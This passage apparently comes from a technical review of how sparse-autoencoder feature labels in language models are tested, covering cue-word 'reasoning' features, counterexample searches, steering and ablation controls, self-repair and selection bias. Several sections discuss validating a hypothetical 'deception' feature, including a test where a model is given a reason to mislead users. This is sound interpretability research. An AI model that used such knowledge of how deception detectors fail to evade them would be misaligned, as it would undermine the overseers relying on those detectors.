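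They used Cohen's d to compare 500 texts with the words inserted to 500 without, and classified each feature by its largest effect across eight ways of inserting the words. The last column below gives the total counts across their 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

| Effect of the inserted words | Threshold | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
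| Large ("token-driven") | d ≥ 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Medium ("partially token-driven") | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Small ("weakly token-driven") | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Negligible ("context-dependent") | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 26% |

The share of features that responded at least weakly ranged from 45% to 90% across these 14 configurations. Across all 22 configurations, including eight with other models or other ranking scores, the range was 43% to 96%. Every shortlist had 100 features except one, which had 78.

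Taking the best of eight attempts inflates the effects a little, but chance can explain few of these results. With 500 pieces in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. The bigger problem is that a small effect may not be enough to call a feature token-driven. If only medium and large effects count, the share of token-driven features is 56% in the main configurations and 8% to 20% in the four that used Gemma 2 models.

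The raw activations also give mixed results. In the main configuration with the fewest responsive features, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words seem to account for nearly all of the difference. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure insertion closed only about a third of the gap.

### A search for counterexamples

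A feature that ignores a few inserted words might still respond to a longer verbal pattern. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts. Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting, then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the feature's top reasoning texts without changing their meaning.

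A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each.

For example, one of the texts that activate feature 1123 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct most strongly is a child's arithmetic problem in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The writer decides to examine the numbers first and then concludes that the right operation is subtraction. Another text opens with "First, I should consider the importance of consistency". A labeller might reasonably call this feature "planning how to solve a problem".

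Gemini instead proposed a first-person template with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" and sequence words such as "first" and "next". It wrote a passage whose narrator "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans" to support some developers, and the feature fired strongly. It also rewrote the sticker problem without the narration, so that Jane starts with 7, gives away 4, and subtracting gives the number left. The arithmetic is the same, but the feature barely fired or did not fire at all. The lexical description predicts both results, and the "planning" label seems to predict neither.

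None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met the criteria, nor did any of the 126 examined in the other eight. Some features were on more than one shortlist, so there may be fewer than 374 distinct features.

### Why a sparsity penalty might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. They write the model's activation vector during reasoning as

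h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a direction of length 1 that represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that differs between ways of writing the same reasoning. It is spread evenly over m other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets its overall size. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these m + 1 directions, all at right angles, and the activations zᵢ are the ones that minimise

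‖h − Σᵢ zᵢ vᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The solution treats each direction separately. It shrinks the component of h in that direction by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ/2. The cue is a single component of size a, so it loses only λ/2. The varied part has m components with a typical size of b/√m. As m grows, each one gets smaller, until nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives:

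expected squared size recovered ≤ b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

Here u is the threshold divided by the typical size of a component, and b² is the squared size of the whole varied part. For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. The cue then keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64% of its squared size, whatever the value of m. With 100 other directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% of the varied part survives. With 400, u is 4 and less than 0.01% survives. A similar result holds for TopK SAEs. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require a more specific feature to take over from a general one.

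The model is very simple, and the researchers offer it only as motivation for their experiments. It assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how an SAE learns one. More importantly, g averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing that all instances of reasoning share. If the model also had a direction that was active whenever it checked a step, whatever the wording, the penalty would preserve that direction as well as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours what is stable over what varies, but not that the stable part must be a word.

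### Whether the tests were fair

The criteria are strict, since three counterexamples of each kind can be enough to reject a feature. Even a very good detector might fail after 50 attempts of each kind. But Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 searches, and 75% of those ended within two rounds. In these searches, at least three of at most ten candidates of each kind were counterexamples, so counterexamples were easy to find. The search doesn't measure these features' error rates on ordinary text, because Gemini designed its texts to cause errors.

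Gemini also made the final classification, so the results depend partly on what it counts as reasoning. It classified a passage about checking car tyres as non-reasoning, although the narrator looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre seems low. Many people would call that practical reasoning. The sticker paraphrase is also debatable, because it leaves out the decision about which operation to use, and a planning feature could correctly stay inactive on it. Some other false negatives are more convincing. For example, feature 444 did not activate on a paraphrase in which the narrator subtracts 27 from 100 and explains why borrowing is necessary.

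The insertions also make the text unnatural, since web text rarely starts with three stray tokens. The comparison texts had no insertions, so some of the effect might come from adding odd words of any kind. Inserting random tokens in the same places would test this. Gemini's fluent passages avoid the problem, but the researchers used them only for features that had responded weakly or not at all to the inserted tokens.

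A feature might both respond to a cue and contribute to reasoning. If a model often changes its plan after writing "wait", a feature that detects the word could help cause the change. Ma and colleagues concede that they haven't ruled out such features, or reasoning that is spread over many features. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives some evidence of mixing. Suppressing features that seemed important for reasoning severely damaged a model's ability to produce formal output, which the paper takes as a sign that the same features encode reasoning and formal output. But removing very active features may damage a model's output in general.

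Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three top-ranked features, at twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, though they describe the effect on benchmark performance as small in their plain-language summary. Steering this strong may have disrupted the model, so the result is poor evidence either way.

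Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could point out that the critics used their SAE for one of the models but chose features by enrichment, not by ReasonScore. The critics therefore did not directly test the features behind the original claim, unless some were on both lists. None of the 40 features they examined from that SAE passed, but for the 20 chosen with mathematics problems, only 14 of Gemini's verdicts were high-confidence, the fewest for any group of 20 in the main experiments.

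Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for the steering evidence. Amplifying a "wait" feature makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then backtrack because of habits it already had. The finding that the features exist only after reasoning training is also ambiguous, because that training would teach a model to use words like "wait" as well as to reason.

### Separating the words from the reasoning

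The counterexample search found errors but didn't measure how common they were. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built on it with a test that gives rates. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each SAE and kind of reasoning, the researchers used 400 passages to pick the best feature and kept the other 100 for testing. They set the feature's cutoff so that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents exceeded it.

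The language model then wrote two new versions of each test passage. The first kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, so the share of these versions detected is the recall without cues. The second kept the cue words and the topic but removed the reasoning, so any detection is a false positive.

The features from two token-level SAEs, which encode each token separately as most SAEs do, detected fewer than 5% of the passages that backtracked without cues. This supports Ma and colleagues with a different model and fluent text. But Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, and its backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages. The model's activations evidently contained information about backtracking that didn't depend on the usual words, and this SAE captured some of it in one feature.

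The design of the comparison favours the new SAE, however. The cue-free passages left out words that had activated the token-level features, and the cue-only passages included such words. There was no equivalent test for the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people searching for examples of reasoning will often come across passages without the usual cues.

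The combined score averages recall on the cue-free passages and correct rejection of the cue-only ones, across all five kinds of reasoning. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of a related chunk-level design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and correctly reject every cue-only one, so even the better features are unreliable detectors. Because the passages describe events and decisions, a feature for stories in which people change their plans could also score well without being active when the model revises its own answer.

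### Measuring sensitivity on fresh text

Researchers can look for false negatives without choosing a label first. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on text similar to its own activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, 15 short examples for each feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't include labels with the examples because, in early trials, adding automatic labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think some of the labels were too general.

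Most of the features tested in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, had high sensitivity. But sensitivity was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the label score, which measures how well an automatic label predicts a feature's activity. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. A researcher could not identify these features from their label scores alone.

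The fault could have been in the new texts, so annotators compared some of them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from that feature's examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features.

Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. These averages cover only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired when the researchers cut their examples to about 20 tokens. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. They could easily exclude a feature for strategic deception, which might be rare and depend on a long conversation.

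High sensitivity also doesn't mean that a feature has high recall for the concept in its label. If all the examples of a "deception" feature are melodramatic scenes, the language model will write more melodramatic scenes. The feature may fire on every new scene and still fail to fire on a lie in a business email.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests the label more directly by measuring "generative accuracy". Given only the label, a language model writes ten new sentences meant to activate the feature strongly. The score is the share of these sentences that activate the feature above half its recorded maximum. This threshold is demanding, since a sentence that reaches 40% of the maximum counts as a failure.

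A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature fires inconsistently. Tian and colleagues' method helps to distinguish these by testing the feature on new texts modelled on its examples and on texts written from its label. Both tests need to use the same activation threshold. If the feature fires on the texts modelled on its examples but not on those written from its label, the label is probably wrong. If it often fails to fire on either kind, a better label may not help. For a "deception" feature, the texts written from the label should include plain lies, forged records and misleading omissions, because a language model that isn't told to vary its examples might write ten versions of the same scene.

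## Testing a label by steering and ablation

A label can predict exactly when a feature fires and still be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers test this by changing the feature's activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as the label implies.

### Ways to change a feature

The simplest form of steering adds the same amount of a feature's decoder direction at every token:

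x′ = x + c d̂ᵢ

Here d̂ᵢ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and c is the steering coefficient, which is negative when a researcher suppresses the feature. Steering adds the same vector whether or not the feature was active.

Steering coefficients mean different things in different studies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose theirs based on the average length of the activation vector at the steered layer, about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they went up to 1,000 in Qwen but only 10 in Llama. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) multiplied each direction by the feature's highest activation in their dataset, so a coefficient of 2 means twice that activation.

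Researchers ablate a feature by setting it to zero (zero ablation), to its mean value (mean ablation), or to its value on another prompt (resample ablation). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. SAE features are an exception, since zero is their normal inactive value.

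Projection ablation removes everything that lies along the feature's direction, wherever it came from:

x′ = x − (x · d̂ᵢ) d̂ᵢ

In the earlier toy example, x was (3.1, 5.4, 2.0), and feature B had an activation of 2.5 and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Zero ablation subtracts 2.5 units of that direction. Projection ablation subtracts x · d̂ = 4.84 units, and the extra amount is mostly due to the overlap between feature A's direction and B's. If projecting out a "deception" direction makes a model more honest, the change may come partly from other features whose directions overlap with it.

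### Sufficiency, necessity and the original case

Steering upward tests whether a feature can produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the feature. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, for example when two features both affect whether a model gives a false answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how this happens.

| | Switch on A alone | Ablate A when both are active |
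|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | The false answer appears | The false answer remains |
| Both features are needed | Nothing changes | The false answer disappears |

A researcher who only ablates will miss A in the first case, and one who only steers will miss it in the second.

Neither test alone explains a false answer the model has already given, because the feature may have been inactive at the time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about refusals in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more often, that shows the edit's effect under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or what would have happened on one particular prompt.

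To explain a particular false answer, a researcher can rerun the same text up to the point of the answer, ablate the feature from the level it actually reached, and measure how far the probability of the false answer falls. This is unusually easy with language models because everything else can stay the same. However, the result only measures the effect of the edit, and the label may still be wrong. If the "deception" feature also carries a direction for formal refusals, for example, the ablation removes both. An edit can also work through a route that the unedited model never used, as in the earlier three-coordinate example. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) adds that changing a direction may activate backup components that are normally inactive on the task.

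### Compensation by other components

Ablation can also make an important feature look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the Hydra result to individual attention heads on general text, and found the repair imperfect and noisy.

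Suppose a feature adds 2 to the log-odds of a false answer, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. If other components make up 70% of the lost log-odds when the feature is ablated, the probability falls only from 88% to 80%, and a researcher could easily conclude that the feature hardly mattered.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a model can appear to repair itself after an ablation without any component switching on. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict, and other components already opposed them in the unedited model. When an ablation weakens the main signal, this opposition weakens too, which looks like a repair.

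They measure every ablation as a dose. Let a be a neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on a matched statement with the opposite truth value. Setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′) / 2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the opposite statement. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes past its value on the opposite statement. If a is 10 and a′ is 9, the dose is −19. So zero ablation can do much more than remove the signal, and how much more varies from prompt to prompt.

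Ahmad and colleagues found that for 68 of 81 downstream components, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the dose between −1 and 1. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, meaning they worked against the main neurons. This favours steady opposition over a backup that switches on at some threshold, at least for neurons and attention components on this one task. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with SAE features. Sparse features may avoid the worst of the dose problem, because many will be inactive on the matched prompt. Their activation there, a′, is then 0, so zero ablation gives a dose of exactly −1.

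Danilov and colleagues report that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they had already linked to it. They attribute this to redundancy among features and among token positions, and rely on steering instead. That is a reasonable practical choice, but a researcher who explains every failed ablation this way makes the label impossible to refute. It is better to ablate all the features that seem to share the concept, at every relevant position, and compare the result with ablating the same number of other features that fire about as often. If ablating the features that seem to share the concept doesn't change the behaviour either, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on them.

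### Anthropic's study of bias features

Early steering demonstrations mostly consisted of a few striking conversations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering on standard tests. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, using steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. This range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

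When steered, some features did what their labels suggest. Raising the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But steering also had off-target effects. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. Steering the anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

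Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a feature to match its effect on the output. The study has three limits that matter for later work. The researchers steered the model on the user's question as well as the answer, so a feature could change how the model processed the question. They estimated each result from ten samples per question, which made the scores noisy. With 29 features and many scores, the largest surprises are partly a result of making so many comparisons.

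Accuracy alone can only show where steering is harmless. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, who later tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on another model, point out that accuracy might stay high in the usable range because the steering does very little. The large political effects rule this out for some of the features.

### Controls for a steering effect

Steering a model hard in almost any direction will change its output, so the first step is to measure how much steering in a meaningless direction changes it. Danilov and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, in a study of how its default assistant differs from the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. For each feature, they generated 72 steered answers in six groups of 12 and had a language model describe the effect. They kept a feature if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 answers showed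 the effect.

They then put 50 random directions per layer through the same procedure, with strengths drawn from those of the real features. At the three layers they studied, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 passed. The language model's judgements of individual answers matched a human annotator's 92% of the time, so most random directions at the first two layers did have a consistent effect that someone could describe.

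The type of effect was more informative. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had effects too weak or inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features. None of these random directions made the model bring its assistant persona into a role or story, but only a few selected features did (8 of 108 at the earliest layer, 5 of 225 at the middle one and 2 of 196 at the latest). If random directions did this at the same rates, the chance of seeing none would be about 6%, 50% and 80% respectively, so this comparison is only useful at the earliest layer.

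Random SAE features are a stricter control than random directions, because the SAE learned them from the model's own activity. Danilov and colleagues used 40 random features when they measured whether steering moved the model's internal state towards the personas or towards the assistant. A feature can cause such a shift just because its direction happens to point that way, so they used the random features to estimate this passive part of the shift and subtracted it.

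Testing unrelated tasks shows whether steering or ablation affects only the labelled behaviour. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on artificial data with known features, divides the drop in the target by the average change in everything else. A ratio near 1 indicates general damage. Similarly, if ablating a "deception" feature cuts false answers by 20 percentage points and correct arithmetic by 18, it has probably damaged the model generally. The audit's first steering code always pushed a feature upward, even when the feature's direction was the reverse of the concept's. Testing both signs catches this error, which could also affect other studies.

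Averages can hide effects in the wrong direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts, without an SAE. All seven ways of building them had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. A report on a steered feature should therefore include the share of prompts on which steering moved the behaviour the wrong way.

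### Comparing the best of many with the best of many

Researchers often steer with a whole shortlist and report the feature with the largest effect. This inflates the result in the same way as picking the highest enrichment score. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 10% of its answers, and a researcher steers with 100 features that have no effect at all, generating 50 completions for each. The standard error of each measured rate is

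√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points

The best of the 100 will typically show the behaviour in about 11 of its 50 completions (22%), so it will seem to have raised the rate by 10 percentage points or slightly more.

| Inert candidates | Typical rate for the best one | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 10% | 0 points |
| 10 features | 17% | 7 points |
| 100 features | 22% | 12 points |
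| 100 features at 5 strengths each | 25% | 15 points |

Comparing the best of 100 features with a single random direction would therefore show a large difference even if none of them had any effect. Comparing it with the best of 10 random directions would still leave a gap of about 5 points. The fair comparison is with the best of 100 random directions, tested on the same prompts, at the same strengths and with the same number of completions. This serves the same purpose as shuffling the labels does for enrichment scores. Measuring these controls is safer than relying on the table, because random directions often have real effects and the best of 100 may exceed 22%.

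The researcher can also measure the top-scoring feature again. With 500 new completions, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and a gain that came from luck will mostly disappear. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with the same problem in randomised experiments, distinguishes how large the estimated effect is from how good the choice was. Steering with the top-scoring feature may still be the best choice, even though its measured effect is too large.

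### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen apply these controls most fully, in their study of introspective answers. They arrange the possible experiments in a grid, with rows for a single feature, several features together, and a random direction, and columns for steering coefficients. They argue that the usual check on a label covers only one cell, the labelled feature steered alone at one typical strength.

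One of their features in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on answers that open by denying personal thoughts or emotions. They steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is sentient, with 96 answers at each strength. In the table, lexical diversity is the share of distinct words in an answer, relative to unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its vocabulary is sufficiently varied.

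| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged as broken by a standard detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Lexical diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Amplifying a disclaimer feature at +500 made the model take on a contemplative voice, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination." If the label held at that strength, the model should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label described how the feature behaves around its normal level, but not what the direction does at other levels.

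There are two reasons for caution. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, and most drifted into repeating phrases. The original label may also have been poor. Two language models relabelled the feature from its four top examples, without access to the original label. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. The contemplative voice would be much less surprising from a feature with that label.

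Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B produced cleaner text. At a strength of −200, every answer used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% of unsteered answers. Diversity was 0.98, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most answers had both the "we" and a disclaimer, although the paper describes the new voice as replacing the disclaimer. The label predicted some of the change, but not the "we".

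Two other Qwen features show why steering must be tested at several strengths. With the first, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1,000. With the second, the share rose slightly, then fell to 1.4% at +1,000, where 88.9% of the answers were word loops or nonsense. That drop could be mistaken for a switch to another voice.

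### Three features together, and random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next tested the disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of the three at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at −500 often produced text that kept the form of a recipe but had invented codes in place of content, such as "Vc. 100+" where an ingredient's quantity should be. They describe the features as individually substitutable but jointly necessary for producing sensible content.

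They tested five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, to see whether any three features would have the same effect. They also tested 50 random directions to see whether any push of that size would. The single feature, the set of three and the random directions in the table all made the activation vector 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned it by the same angle.

| Condition | Answers with invented codes | 95% interval | Flagged by the standard detector |
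|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8% to 18.7% | 4.2% |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2% to 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | 0 of 360 | 0% to 1.1% | 8.3% to 54.2% |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.1% to 0.5% | 8.5% |

The interval for the three features doesn't overlap with the intervals for the other sets or the random directions. The true intervals are probably wider, because many answers share a prompt. But the difference also holds on the recipe prompt alone (4 of 12 against 2 of 400). When the researchers read the flagged answers, all seven from the three features were real cases, while at least three of the six from random directions were ordinary abbreviations or explanations in brackets.

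The comparison shows that these three features cause an unusual kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage than random directions, which the standard detector flagged twice as often. The code detector matches such specific patterns, including "Vc." followed by a number, that whoever wrote it had probably read the three features' output first. A detector designed around one random direction's odd outputs might single out that direction just as strongly.

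The claim that the three features are jointly necessary is weaker than it sounds, because suppressing all three also pushes the model harder than suppressing one. Three nearly perpendicular pushes of 500 add up to one of about 955, so the fair comparison is a single feature at −1,000 rather than −500. At that strength, the intervals for one feature and three overlap slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the standard detector flagged 20.8% of practical answers under joint suppression, 12.5% under an equally large push along one feature, and none under random directions. In that model, much of the difference between one feature and three seems to come from the size of the push.

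Suppression at this strength is also not the same as removal. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher in the introspective answers than in the practical ones. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, a coefficient of −500 subtracts about 40 times that difference. Ablating all three features from their normal levels would be a much better test of whether the model needs them.

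The random-direction result was more robust in the other models, where the standard detector was enough to show it. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of practical answers, while steering equally far in random directions broke 1.7%. With the sign reversed, the figures were 2.8% and 5.0%, so the features broke more answers than random directions only when they were amplified.

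### Broken text that passes for coherent

The detector in these tables follows rules common in steering research. It flags answers that are very short, repeat one word at least six times in a row, or contain long runs of the same character. It does not flag answers that repeat whole phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three features together in Qwen, the detector flagged none of the practical answers, although their lexical diversity was 0.35 and none was intact.

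Another common check is how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model, but this check favoured the wrong answers. Steering one feature produced looping, comma-separated words, which had only 1.3 times the normal surprise per token because repetition is easy to predict. The contemplative answers had 6.8 times the normal surprise, so a rule that rejects surprising text would have kept the loops and discarded the change of voice.

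The researchers searched 50 features for further changes of voice and found none. This is weak evidence about how common such changes are, because the search used both checks and because Qwen's text had usually begun to break down by the time its voice changed. Lexical diversity is a better automatic check, though they chose the cutoff for intact answers by inspection and didn't compare it with human ratings.

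### Coffee, coffins and steering by words

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The basic demonstrations worked. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with this feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

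Other features were less predictable:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, but tea at 6 and 8, where the grammar also began to fail.
- A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at 2, 5 and 10.
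- Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee", but fired on different words and had different effects.

Ronge and colleagues present these results as warnings, not failure rates. They fixed the random seed and showed short continuations for selected prompts, so any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. Steering with a random direction of the same size would have tested this. The robin is harder to dismiss because it appeared at three steering strengths. The different effects of features with identical labels are weaker evidence, since the same concept could have different effects at different depths. Steering tended to produce chaos in early layers and did little in late ones. The SAEs also had about 32,000 features per layer, compared with 34 million in Anthropic's largest, so the failures don't directly refute the results on Claude.

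One of the three "references to coffee" features also fired on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it on a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used "casket", which kept the meaning and changed only the word. Suppressing a feature labelled for exposure to hazards likewise made the model describe a photographer changing "the way a picture looks" instead of the exposure.

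Steering upward can also work through words, by directly raising the scores of those that a dashboard lists as promoted by the feature. If each unit of steering adds 0.5 to the score of "secret" and c is 10, the score rises by 5, which multiplies the odds of the word by about 150. The model may then write about secrets because the word is already on the page. A judge reading the result will probably agree that the feature is about deception.

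A wrong label is hard to detect when the same words are used to choose a feature and to test it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked their features using certain nouns, then measured steering partly by counting those nouns. In Llama, amplifying the top feature put such words into 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, and the text stayed as varied as normal. This is good evidence that the feature controls a vocabulary, but the same kind of test would give poor evidence for a label that names a motive.

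A test of a "deception" feature needs an outcome that doesn't depend on words about deception. A researcher could ask factual questions with one-letter answers that the model normally gets right, and give it a reason to mislead the user in half of them. If steering increases false answers equally in both halves, the feature is probably just making the model less accurate. If false answers increase mainly in the half with a reason to mislead, that would fit the label much better, provided that the researcher tests as many control features as candidate "deception" features and the best control doesn't produce the same pattern.

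Restricting steering to certain tokens can also help test a label. Danilov and colleagues found four features that made the model drop a persona and comment on the role as an assistant. Three of them worked even after the persona had replied, but only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message. If these features merely promoted assistant-like words, steering during the model's own reply should have been enough.

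## Choosing and describing features by their effects

Researchers usually choose a feature and name it from the texts that activate it before they steer with it. They can instead measure the effects of many features first, and use those effects to decide which features to study and what to call them. This is worth the extra work only if the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects.

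### Early evidence from neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The study drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had the best automatic scores. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the words and phrases the neuron fired on.

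The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their explanations predicted. For a neuron explained as "years", they might give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the one it has on a prompt about another year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. The test is demanding because a model may spread a year over many neurons, so replacing one could change very little. SAEs were supposed to solve this problem by representing each concept as a single direction.

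### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave each SAE feature one score for its inputs and one for its effects. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, the list that a dashboard shows. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next token, and calculated

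P = (1 − r / V) × p

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. Because V is large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the probability that the amplified model assigns to the highest-ranked token on the list.

In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and also has "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

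Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and these often promoted words that commonly appear with their top word. For example, a feature whose top word was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

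The names of the scores are slightly misleading. The "hair" feature's input score of 0 means only that it fires on different words from the ones it promotes, and something recognisable may still activate it. Both scores were low in the middle layers, probably because features there have little direct connection with particular words. A feature for deception might well be in those layers, and selecting features by output score would exclude it if it worked by changing what later layers do.

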